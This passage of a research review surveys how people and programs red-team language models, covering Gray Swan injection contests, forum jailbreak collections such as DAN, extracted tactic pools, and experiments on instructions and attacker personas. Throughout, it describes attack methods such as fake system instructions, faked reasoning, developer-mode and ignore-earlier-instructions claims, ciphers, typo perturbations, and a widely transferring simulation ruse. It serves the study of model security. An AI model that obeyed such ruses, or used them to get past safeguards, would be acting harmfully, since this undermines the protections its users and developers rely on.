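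Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of cases, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks in the chat. Scenarios differed in which kind of attack they allowed, so part of this gap may come from the tasks. The overall success rate was 12.7%, well above the 3.4% calculated from Gray Swan's totals, probably because Zou and colleagues divide by user sessions and a session could contain many attempts.

In three especially common approaches, attackers wrote text that looked like new system instructions, reasoning in which the model had already approved the request, or the start of a new session with different facts. All three pass off the attacker's text as something more trustworthy, so they could be seen as techniques for a single strategy.

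Gray Swan followed this with a three-week competition on indirect injection alone, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. This time an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply, so that the user would suspect nothing. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, but only 13% of their submissions passed. In HackAPrompt, where anyone could check the target phrase at a glance, 83% of submissions passed.

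Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attacks into 27 "strategies", though many are closer to techniques. Faking the model's reasoning had the highest success rate (4.3%), followed by telling the model to suppress its safety checks (4.1%) and by promises and threats (4.0%), all only slightly above the average for all attempts. The most successful strategies differed between agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen, and only one was in the top three for more than one of these settings. A fixed ranking of strategies would therefore be of little use for choosing how to test a particular agent.

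How hard it was to break the model an attack first worked on was a better guide to whether the attack would transfer. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. The 2025 competition had shown the same pattern.

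The attack that transferred most widely was a claim that the agent was inside a simulation with a control panel. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical versions that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. A researcher who counts only successful attacks can therefore mistake one person's idea for a popular strategy.

Gray Swan has since made the competition a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a Reflection AI model, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company relaunched the Arena in October 2026 to focus on AI agents. The first challenge, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, offered $300,000 and added new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored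 it. Competitors attacked agents running in the same kind of software that customers use, and the rules required a human to direct any agent under test.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The best performer in the original Arena in 2024 was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots. Planting text where an agent will find it takes more technical skill, though Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate in any subject could still learn it fairly quickly. He said the Arena's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking if the company had not worked hard to keep its members interested. If he is right, later competitions will attract more technical entrants, and a shift towards technical strategies could reflect who enters as much as which strategies work.

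### What a prize pays for

Prizes encourage attackers to make many attempts. In the indirect injection competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. A developer who tested a model for an afternoon would have found very few of these successes. Competitions also show how attackers adapt if the organisers change the defences and record failed attempts, as they did in LLMail-Inject. If a program determines success by checking for a certain phrase or action, judges are unlikely to disagree about the result.

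That precision depends on choosing targets that can be judged from a single conversation, which rules out most kinds of bias. An organiser could pay for a well-designed comparison of many stories about different groups, but would need an expert to judge it and would struggle to publish a live leaderboard. None of the four categories in the 2025 Arena (leaked secrets, harmful objectives, prohibited content and prohibited actions) specifically covered unequal treatment of different groups.

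Attempts guided by curiosity score badly in competitions for a similar reason. The interviewee who asked for a fight scene and was delighted to get a conversation about feelings would have scored zero, and would have had to go back to the fight scene. Some people surely enter competitions for fun, but a record of their attempts doesn't distinguish that motive from the desire for prize money.

Even serious harms can go unscored. In one Arena scenario, the attacker had to make an agent mark an email about an important deadline as read, so that its user would miss it. A program checked for that action. If an attack had instead made the agent delete the user's entire inbox, the program would have recorded a failure, and the competitor would have had reason to try something else.

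## Attack prompts collected from forums and chat logs

People who post a jailbreak on a forum or type one into an ordinary chatbot have no organiser to set their target or score their attempts. Researchers can collect these prompts afterwards without having influenced them, but they never meet the people who wrote them and have only the text to study.

### Seventy-eight prompts from one website

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, took 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide. They compared their answers, revised the patterns and sorted the prompts again, and ended with ten patterns of three types:

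- *pretending* keeps the request but changes its setting, for example by giving the model a character to play or a research experiment to carry out
- *attention shifting* also changes the task, so that the model is continuing a text, translating or working out what a program would print
- *privilege escalation* claims that the restrictions no longer apply, for example because the model is in a special mode.

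Of the 78 prompts, 76 involved pretending. Liu and colleagues think pretending was popular because it is easy, whereas a translation attack requires two languages.

They also tried every prompt on 40 forbidden questions, five times each. Prompts that simulated a jailbreak had the highest success rate, at 93.5%, and those that used a program had the lowest, at 69%. But each figure comes from only two prompts, as the number of attempts shows. A quarter of the questions, on political campaigning and government decisions, also got an answer every time, and GPT-4 answered them without any jailbreak. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which patterns worked best, even in 2023.

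A single pattern can cover more than one plan. When Damianakis and Psounis compared the ten patterns with their own classification, they found that "research experiment" fitted two categories, because a prompt of this kind may claim that the answer is for a real study or set a story in a laboratory.

### Groups of similar wording

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers identified jailbreaks mostly by the tags users had added. As a check, three people then labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.925.

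To find variants of the same prompt, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Turning "cat" into "carts" takes two. They converted the distances to similarity scores and linked each pair that scored above 0.5. The Louvain algorithm, a standard program, then divided this network into 131 groups of prompts, with many links within groups and few between them. The researchers call these groups "communities".

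This method compares spelling, so it can split prompts that share an idea across several groups. The name DAN is among the ten most characteristic keywords of four of the 11 largest groups, and "BetterDAN" is a keyword of a fifth. A group can also combine several strategies. In the "Advanced" group, attackers told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, claimed that it was in developer mode and demanded that it invent an answer if it didn't have the real one.

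Copying makes it hard to tell how popular a strategy was, as with the near-identical attacks in the Gray Swan competition. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, so many of those may have been passing on prompts from elsewhere.

### How long prompts last

About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. These small groups lasted an average of 42 days from first to last appearance, and the larger ones lasted 208. The group around the original DAN prompt lasted 276 days, from January to October 2023. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share and adapt a prompt when it works, and that prompts that don't spread soon disappear.

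Their own tests give this explanation little support. Prompts from the 11 largest groups succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, compared with 64.4% for a random sample from the other groups. Larger groups would also span more time by chance, even if all the prompts worked equally well throughout. Two posts on random days of the same year are on average 122 days apart, while the first and last of 20 posts are about 330 days apart.

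The dates also record when people posted a prompt, not how long it worked. Someone may share a jailbreak that has already stopped working, or a website may close while its prompts still work. (Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023.) Some groups were still receiving new prompts when the collection ended, so their full lifespans are unknown.

A better test is to try the same prompts on successive versions of a model. Shen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, using five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and 390 forbidden questions that GPT-4 wrote. The table gives the success rate per attempt.

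| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question asked plainly | Question with a jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% |

By November, someone who asked the question directly was four times as likely to get an answer as someone who used a famous jailbreak. The researchers then added a harmless question, such as what 1 + 1 is, to jailbreak prompts that had stopped working. The model refused to answer that too, so the jailbreak text, not the request, was evidently triggering the refusals. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

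Small changes to the wording made the attacks partly effective again. With typos in 5% of the words, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8%, slightly below the rate for plain questions. The highest success rate for any single prompt rose from 47.7% to 85.7% with typos in 10% of the words.

Inie's interviewees thought that techniques stop working before strategies do. These results suggest that a particular wording can stop working before either. The interview study counts DAN as a technique, and it outlasted many of the prompts that used it. A few months earlier, Liu and colleagues had similarly found that version 5.0 of the DAN prompt worked in 93 of 200 attempts, while version 9.0 worked in all 200. They think OpenAI had begun to block the older versions. However, three of the four versions they compared have the same creation date, so we can't tell from their data how long each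 one worked.

These prompts provide less evidence about whether strategies outlast techniques. The original DAN group stopped growing in October 2023, but a newer group that asked for answers as narratives was still growing in mid-December. That fits the interviewees' claim, since people kept using fiction after one well-known way of using it had faded. But a single year is a short time to watch for a strategy to expire.

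### Tactics extracted from chat logs

Chat logs include attempts that people would not have bothered to post. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) drew on two large public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had not been instructed to attack anything. The researchers started with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful. They sent each prompt to Tulu 2 7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 prompts that produced harmful replies.

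The researchers read about 200 of these and defined 35 "tactics", then had GPT-4 analyse the whole set. For each prompt, GPT-4 stated the underlying request plainly, listed every tactic it recognised from the 35, and defined any new ones. It also had to quote the words that showed each tactic and give a reason. It listed 105,438 tactics in all, about six per prompt. The researchers then merged duplicates by grouping definitions with similar meanings, which produced 5,688 clusters.

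The total partly reflects the instructions. The researchers told GPT-4 to be exhaustive but not to make up irrelevant tactics, and it found 884 tactics even in 500 queries from a public safety-training dataset that they considered insufficiently adversarial. Their choice of conversations also affects the total. Escalation over several messages can't appear in single-turn conversations, and prompts that failed against Tulu 2 never reached GPT-4.

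### Plans, moves and rewordings

The researchers later released a pool of this material, which several automated systems have used. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, GPT-4 wrote the pool's 50,050 harmful queries. The tactics come from real users' prompts, though mostly in GPT-4's words. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, count 50,500 queries and 13,311 tactics, and write that both came from the internet.

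Nobody has 13,311 different plans for attacking a language model. The number is more than twice that of the clusters, so if the pool comes from the same extraction, it must contain many entries that the researchers' own method would treat as duplicates. The published examples also show that the entries are at different levels:

- *Plans*: one tactic is to put the request in a fictional situation where it would be appropriate. Inie and colleagues would call this world building, which is a strategy.
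- *Moves*: another tactic is to ask politely. The hand-made list also has separate entries for putting the request into a conversation, a play script and two kinds of data file, which are all ways of changing its form.
- *Rewordings*: one cluster contains seven definitions that all amount to inventing a scenario, with phrases such as "imaginative" in one and "make-believe" in another.

Some entries describe harmful requests rather than methods. One of the 35 hand-made tactics is to make an unusual harmful request, and one cluster includes a direct demand for harmful content. The clusters can also combine tactics that should be separate. For example, one includes both threatening the model's existence and having it play a character without rules.

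Most of the 13,311 are therefore probably moves and rewordings. Zymet and colleagues clustered the tactics that had succeeded against Llama 3 70B, well over a thousand of them, and found nine families, including fictitious framing, role-playing and obfuscation. That is close to the 12 strategies from the interviews, which suggests that a strategy is a much broader category than a "tactic" in this pool. The match may be a coincidence, though, because the number of families depends on the clustering settings.

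### Collections from 2025 and 2026

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian combined six datasets totaling 2.2 million conversations, including logs of ordinary use and the DEF CON transcripts. They compared jailbreaks with normal conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far a program could compress the text. Most differences were negligible. The largest was in length, but a randomly chosen successful jailbreak would be longer than a randomly chosen normal conversation only about 60% of the time.

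In WildChat, the only dataset with dates over a long enough period to show trends, users' messages did not become more complex or more toxic. The model's replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because of an update. Creo and colleagues conclude that human attackers have reached a limit and that there is no escalating arms race.

That conclusion depends on how they define a jailbreak. They count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a program rates both the user and the chatbot as toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user is toxic. A polite request for a drug recipe inside a story would probably count as normal, while an angry customer who swears at a chatbot would count as a failed attacker. Users' methods could also change while complexity stays constant, because users could replace every technique with another of similar length and vocabulary.

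Still, the study is a useful correction to the forum collections. Shen's posted jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as the other prompts, and grew longer over the year. People who write a prompt for others to reuse may put everything they know into it, while someone attacking a chatbot for themselves can type a line or two and see what happens.

Newer figures also show that a prompt's presence on a forum is poor evidence that it works. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks across online communities and found that attacks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub 1.3%. These are pooled rates, so a few prompts may work often while most never do. The gap between these rates and Shen's 68.5% doesn't measure how much safer models have become, because the studies used different models and prompts, and GPT-3.5 would have answered many of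 Shen's questions without a jailbreak.

Experienced red-teamers also seem to use different methods from the ones people post. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people who attacked the safeguards of released models through Anthropic's bug bounty or for the British and American government institutes. Nineteen disguise the request and the reply with a cipher, and the rest use methods such as roleplay and prompt injection. Almost all the prompts in Liu's collection used pretending. The difference may partly reflect how the researchers chose the set, since they needed jailbreaks that a program could apply to any request, and ciphers are well suited to that.

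This set offers some further support for the interviewees' claim about how long strategies last. The interviewees were already encoding requests in the winter of 2022–23, and more than three years later, researchers still considered ciphers and roleplay worth testing on the strongest models.

### Missing attempts and missing authors

Public collections leave out most failed attempts, because people rarely post them. They also leave out some successful ones. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to spread certain prompts, so that developers wouldn't notice them. One group of these prompts took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, so a researcher who collected prompts only from Reddit would have dated these attacks almost five months too late.

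The prompt writers' goals are often missing too. Liu and colleagues define a jailbreak prompt as a general template into which the user inserts a question, so a novelist, a bored student and a fraudster could all have used the same text. Like Shen and colleagues, they supplied their own questions, so their results can't show what people originally wanted from these prompts or whether people chose different strategies for different goals.

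Chat logs usually include the request but not the user's reason for making it. Creo and colleagues ignored intent because it is difficult to measure. The reasons that accompany the WildTeaming tactics are GPT-4's explanations of how each tactic works, and nobody asked the users whether those explanations matched what they intended.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) categorized existing jailbreak prompts, then studied how 92 participants of varied expertise wrote them. But these participants attacked a model because researchers had asked them to, unlike the people on the forums.

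## Experiments that vary the attacker's instructions, persona or persuasion

Researchers who ask people to attack a model can assign them a technique, instructions or a character to play. If everything else stays the same, a difference in the success rate probably comes from what the researcher assigned. In the Sapienza exercise, by contrast, gradual escalation did well, but the students chose their own techniques and may have escalated on the tasks where it was easiest. Interviews and transcripts can't separate causes like these either.

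Experimenters cannot assign experience, however, so novices and experts may also differ in other ways. The 92 participants in *Don't Listen To Me* had diverse backgrounds, and they often succeeded regardless of how much they knew about language models. They also devised jailbreak patterns new to the researchers, who had already collected 448 prompts from forums and websites.

The models of that time were easy to attack. The same researchers built a program in which a language model rewrote 766 failed prompts, and 729 of them (95%) then produced harmful content. A novice's success was therefore weak evidence of skill. Expertise could still have helped, since experts can succeed faster or with harder requests even when novices often succeed. Knowledge of the subject may also matter more than knowledge of the models, as Scale AI's red-teamers found when they turned to biology.

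### Instructions for people and for programs

Researchers can vary red-teamers' instructions more easily than their experience. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *framing effect*, in which people respond differently to the same problem depending on how it is presented. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* tests whether red-teaming instructions have a similar effect on what a red team finds.

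The researchers began by reviewing 228 exercises and methods. People wrote the attacks in 38 of them, and the other 190 were automated. The review leaves out fixed jailbreak templates and attacks calculated from a model's internal workings, because neither has instructions to analyse. The researchers found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions:

| Dimension | Range |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Any harmful behaviour, or one area such as medicine |
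| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or a complete worked attack |
| Definitions of harm | None, a short phrase, or a list of categories with criteria |
| Expertise | None required, or a professional licence |
| Target and access | A chat window, or a program's access to a working agent |
| Activity guidelines | A list of forbidden actions, or an order to ignore ethical limits |
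| Role | Attacking only, or also judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A verdict afterwards, or a score that guides the attack |
| Form of the results | Free, or a fixed template |
| Resource limits | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a fixed number of queries |
| Synchronization | Everyone together at an event, or each person alone at any time |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes or an appeal to contribute to AI safety; for programs, a reward signal |

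The activity guidelines differ most between people and programs. Instructions for an attacking model typically open by giving it a role, such as an expert red-teamer, and often tell it that no ethical or legal limits apply. Without this, its safety training might make it refuse. Instructions for people usually open with an objective and often list forbidden actions. For instance, professionals who tested a computer network for Gray Swan could report that deleting data was possible but were not allowed to delete any.

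Instructions can also influence strategy even when they don't mention it. In an exercise run by Meta, crowdworkers had to get a chatbot to use offensive language without using clearly offensive words themselves, and no message could exceed 30 words. The ban on offensive words encourages indirect approaches, and the word limit excludes most of the elaborate settings that Inie's interviewees invented, at least in a single message. In a Korean exercise on stereotypes, participants who got stuck could consult cards that suggested strategies, such as having the model play a devil. If that strategy is common in the transcripts, the cards are an obvious explanation.

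Two exercises may therefore test the same system for the same kind of harm with instructions that share almost no features. The review shows how wide the range is, but its finer comparisons are less reliable. Its appendix lists HackAPrompt, which drew more than 2,800 people, among the exercises with fewer than 100 red-teamers. According to one passage of the review, many automated methods include worked examples in their instructions, but according to another, such examples are rare.

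### Forty-five versions of a task

The researchers took the instructions from five real exercises: the Anthropic, Meta and Korean ones, Gray Swan's network test, and the 2025 agent competition, which *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* attributes to the UK's AI Security Institute. The texts ranged from 73 to 373 words. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, their bodies and their minds) and at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the broad version named only that category, the intermediate version narrowed it to loss of life, and the specific version added a request for instructions for making a particular poison.

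The same model then acted as the red-teamer, following each of the 45 versions to write 100 attack prompts. Its first drafts didn't work, so the researchers used PAIR, an existing method in which the attacking model gets a score for each attempt and rewrites the prompt to do better. They ran the attacks against five open models, three of them from the French company Mistral, for a total of 22,500 attacks. After they removed failed responses, 20,812 remained. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, rated each reply from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

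| Feature of the instructions | Success rate per attack |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | 18.3% broad, 16.1% intermediate, 17.3% specific |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |

These are simple averages, and the features overlap. For example, the longest of the five original texts also has both examples and definitions. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates all the effects together. If *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, the model is

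log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + detail + length + examples + definitions + kind of harm + original text + target model.

The last three terms allow for some harms, texts and targets being easier than others. All four features had statistically significant effects, though the effect of definitions was only just significant (*p* = 0.042). Length was the strongest predictor. Once the model adjusted for the other features, short instructions did better than long ones, the reverse of the result in the table.

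### The effect of detail

The evidence is strongest for the instructions' level of detail, because the researchers set it themselves. Its average effect is small, about two percentage points, but the effects for individual types of harm include larger ones in different directions. From broad to specific instructions, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% with broad instructions to 16.0% at the intermediate level, then rose to 22.7% with specific ones. That rise accounts for the average's entire recovery between the intermediate and specific levels.

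The researchers think specific instructions help an attacker focus but also lead it towards requests that developers have guarded heavily. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% with each of the other two levels, which fits this explanation well. But on Mistral Small, success at the same task rose from 11.5% to 15.7% as the instructions became more specific, presumably because its developers had not guarded those requests as heavily.

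Changing the level of detail also changed the subject. For autonomy, the intermediate version was about violating copyright, and the specific version added a request for a long passage from a published novel. The success rate may have fallen only because models refuse to reproduce novels more often than they refuse requests that threaten people's ability to make their own decisions. Because the experiment used one narrower topic for each kind of harm, it can't separate the effect of being specific from the effect of the topic.

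The rewriting may not always have worked as planned, either. The researchers print one complete example, labelled as the specific version for autonomy. It tells red-teamers to make an assistant take over a user's decisions, but mentions neither copyright nor the novel. Either the label is wrong or the rewriting model failed to do part of its task.

### The effect of examples and definitions

Examples made a larger difference, of more than seven percentage points. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary and may trigger a refusal. Both ideas are plausible, but the study didn't test them by adding examples to one text and removing them from another. The Anthropic and competition texts had examples and the other three did not, so some other difference between the two groups could explain the result. The comparison for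 definitions, between the Meta and competition texts and the rest, has the same weakness. The researchers acknowledge that this part of their study is observational.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a model from a leading developer, which they don't name. It succeeded more often than GLM-4.7-Flash as an attacker and resisted more attacks than the open models as a target. They report in the main text that both repetitions confirmed the findings, but the detailed results are less consistent. When they analysed the stronger target alone, the length of the instructions, previously the strongest predictor, had no significant effect (*p* = 0.328). The effects of detail and examples were barely significant (*p* = 0.047 and 0.049).

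With the stronger attacker, the effects of examples (*p* = 0.083) and definitions (*p* = 0.182) were no longer significant in the first statistical model. They became highly significant once the researchers removed the term for the original text. The researchers justify this by correctly noting that examples and definitions never vary within a text, so the term absorbs part of their effect. But removing it assumes that the five texts don't differ in any other way that matters. The study includes thousands of attacks but only five texts, and more attacks with the same texts would not test that assumption.

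### How much instructions matter

The researchers also compared the effect of the instructions with that of the target model. A typical difference between target models (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical difference between kinds of harm multiplied them by 1.24. For an attack that succeeds 17% of the time, roughly the overall average, these differences would raise the rate to about 21% and 20%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the kind of harm testers look for matters nearly as much as the model they test.

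That conclusion depends on how similar the targets are. When the researchers added the stronger model as a sixth target, the standard deviation between targets rose from 0.273 to 1.742 on the logarithmic scale. A typical difference between targets then multiplied the odds by about 5.7 (*e*^1.742), which would raise the 17% to 54%. The choice of harm can matter about as much as the choice of target among five open models with similar defences, but it matters much less when the comparison includes a well-defended model.

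The implications for people are less clear, because models carried out the instructions, which all came from exercises for human red-teamers. GLM-4.7-Flash refused to write attacks when its reasoning was on, so the researchers turned the reasoning off. Instructions can therefore lower the success rate by making the attacking model reluctant, but a formal definition of hate speech is unlikely to make a paid crowdworker reluctant. People also get bored and adjust their effort to the pay. An invitation to be creative might help them more than it helps a model, or might not help them at all. The researchers hope the simulation will encourage experiments on people, and don't regard it as a substitute for them.

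Their practical advice is sound even if the effects differ for people. A red team may find few harms of one kind because its instructions directed it to other kinds, so the organisers should publish the instructions with the success rate. If the instructions are too dangerous to release, the organisers can describe them along the thirteen dimensions.

### Attackers with an assigned persona

An organiser can also give the attacker a persona. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with the model that wrote the attacks, to see whether different identities would lead it to different approaches. In the DAN and kindly grandmother jailbreaks, by contrast, the target model was asked to play the character.

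Deng and colleagues built on RainbowPlus, an automated method that starts with a set of harmful requests and repeatedly has a language model rewrite them. Each rewrite combines a risk category, such as discrimination, with an attack style, such as misspelling or a historical setting. They added a description of a person and told the model to rewrite the request as that person would. The personas included two experts in some kind of manipulation (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two ordinary AI users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor).

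In two further conditions, a program created a new persona for each request, either an expert or an ordinary user. It then had a model score how well the old and new personas suited the request, and kept the better one. Every condition had 2,000 attacks and used the same selection of starting requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the attacks, received them and judged the results.

A year later, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six targets from the GPT, Qwen and Gemini families. It also measured how diverse the attacks in each condition were by how few words they shared, with higher scores meaning less repetition.

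| Persona | Success rate, 2025 (GPT-4o) | Success rate, 2026 (mean of six models) | Diversity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 18% | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% | 0.670 |

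The experts had an advantage in both studies, and the personas very probably caused it, because the starting requests and the program were the same. The ordinary users had a small advantage in 2025, but in 2026 both fixed ordinary personas did slightly worse than no persona. Many of the 2,000 attacks were rewrites of the same requests, so a gap of two points could easily have been luck. When Deng and colleagues tested the invented ordinary users without the risk categories and attack styles in 2025, 8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 16% for invented experts.

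### Identity, motive and strategy

These results show that a persona can make attacks more successful, but they don't show which part of the persona is responsible. The historical revisionist did best in both studies, and tended to move requests into the past, such as by asking how people did something in the 1920s. A historical setting was already one of the attack styles in RainbowPlus, and Inie and colleagues would probably call it world building. The revisionist's success may therefore have come from the historical setting, which anyone could have used without the persona.

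In 2026, Deng and colleagues proposed that stated motives and goals raise the success rate, while details such as age, occupation and family circumstances make the attacks more varied. Their average results are consistent with this, since their expert personas had motives and their ordinary ones had more personal details. But the two types also differed in skills and attitude, and no condition varied the motive alone. A direct test would be to give the stay-at-home mother persona a political cause, leave the rest of her description unchanged, and compare the two versions.

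Both papers also list the words most typical of successful attacks, such as "narrative" and "spin" for the invented experts, and "homemade" and "prohibition" for the mother. The lists are identical, although the second paper covers five more target models. They probably come from the first experiment with GPT-4o, in which case they add no evidence about the new targets.

A persona could also change what the attacker asked for. In one example, the starting request was for an argument that women are less intelligent than men. Without a persona, the program turned this into a question about misrepresenting sources on race, which failed. With the political strategist persona, it asked which studies a campaign could interpret selectively to promote the idea that men are superior. In another example, the stay-at-home mother persona led it to ask how to argue convincingly for keeping a gun at home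 despite legal restrictions. A model may well answer that more readily than some other requests about weapons, with or without the persona. Because the program could change the request, the success rates combine the effect of a better disguise with the effect of asking for something else.

This also limits another use that Deng and colleagues suggest for personas, which is to check whether a model's refusals are as consistent for a rural retiree or a non-native English speaker as for the kind of user its developers had in mind. The check resembles the grid for testing bias that one of Inie's interviewees described. The comparison is fair only if every persona asks for the same thing. Otherwise, a model might seem to favour retirees because the program gave them milder requests.

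The personas also come from a language model or from short descriptions by researchers, and Deng and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the personas can be stereotypical. An attack that GPT-4o writes while imitating a yoga instructor is no evidence of how real yoga instructors would attack a model.

### Personas written by red-teamers

To see how people would use this approach, Deng and colleagues recruited 11 professionals who evaluate or red-team generative AI. Each spent about ten minutes rewriting three harmful requests by hand, then ten minutes with the risk categories and attack styles. Next, they had half an hour to write their own personas, have a model rewrite requests in character, and edit the results. They thought aloud throughout and gave an interview at the end.

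Participants received no instruction on whether to write in the first or third person, and all but one wrote at least one persona about themselves. These mostly described hobbies, work and where they had grown up, much like the ordinary-user personas in the automated experiment. Third-person personas described expertise and skills. One participant invented a spy who spoke three languages and had posed as an English teacher in Moscow. Two participants included attack strategies in the description, such as psychological manipulation.

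Participants were more reluctant to make a request more harmful when writing as themselves. One explained that writing "I" felt too close ("I kept pulling back"), whereas the third person felt more like an experiment. The only participant who never wrote a first-person persona preferred a fictional character for a similar reason. If this is a general tendency, red-teamers asked to attack as themselves may miss the worst things a model will do, while those given fictional villains may miss what happens to ordinary users. Writing as somebody else might also spare red-teamers some distress, and Deng and colleagues see this as a reason to let them switch between the two perspectives.

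However, the participants chose the pronoun themselves, and when they changed it they usually changed the content too, from their own hobbies to a spy's skills. The spy may have been easier to push further because he was a spy, whichever pronoun the participant used. To test the pronoun's effect, the researchers would have to assign it and have people write about the same character as "I" and as "he".

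The prompts generated from participants' own personas often surprised them. A product designer got back an attack in which a designer wanted help with a speech against the needs of disabled people, because accessibility work was taking up too much time. The attack worked, and the participant would not have thought of it. Several people valued such suggestions mainly for giving them new ideas when they were stuck, and adapted them instead of using them unchanged. One complained that most of the rewritten prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group, which is a problem if the aim is to find out how members of that group would use a model.

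Participants who edited the rewritten prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues conclude that editing is the more productive use of time, but they are cautious because of the sample size. The confidence intervals are wide, from 0.35 to 0.94 for editing and from −0.91 to −0.14 for personas. Participants had only half an hour, so writing more personas left less time to edit, and the two correlations may largely reflect this trade-off. Failed attacks could also have led participants to write more personas, since someone whose attacks keep failing has a good reason to start again with a new one.

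The counts may contain an error. Deng and colleagues report that one participant made nine edits and had four successes, while P03, who wrote the most personas, made three edits and had no successes. But a few paragraphs later they describe how P03 adapted a suggestion about choreography and jailbroke the model. They may have counted only some kinds of success, but they don't explain the difference. With 11 participants, changing a single value could noticeably alter a correlation.

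The study also cannot show that personas work better than attack styles or unaided writing, because everyone used the three methods in the same order. By the time participants reached the personas, they had practised for 20 minutes and seen examples of other attacks, and they may also have been getting tired. Deng and colleagues point this out and recommend varying the order or giving each method to a different group. Their most useful evidence is probably what the participants said while they worked, which resembles the reflection-in-action that Inie and colleagues describe. Several participants went back and changed a persona after seeing what the model produced from it.

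### Persuasion as an experimental variable

Inie's interviewees also described persuading a model as if it were a person. Testing whether this works requires separating persuasion from everything else in a message, which the persona experiments don't do. Deng and colleagues found in 2025 that words such as "story", "convince" and "compelling narrative" were typical of successful attacks by invented ordinary users, and they link this to storytelling and persuasion. But an attacker who asks for a compelling narrative wants the model to persuade somebody else. The mother's request about the gun is an example. She gives the model a little context about herself, but most of the persuasion in her message is what she asks the model to produce.

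Zeng and colleagues (2024) addressed the question more directly in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, which introduced attacks called Persuasive Adversarial Prompts. A more recent paper, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, mentions in explaining its choice of PAIR for its simulation that these prompts were ineffective on its target models.

The targets included the first version of Mistral's 7B model, which dates from 2023, before Zeng's paper appeared. If the persuasive prompts failed on that model too, the whole explanation can't be that developers have since trained their models to resist persuasion.

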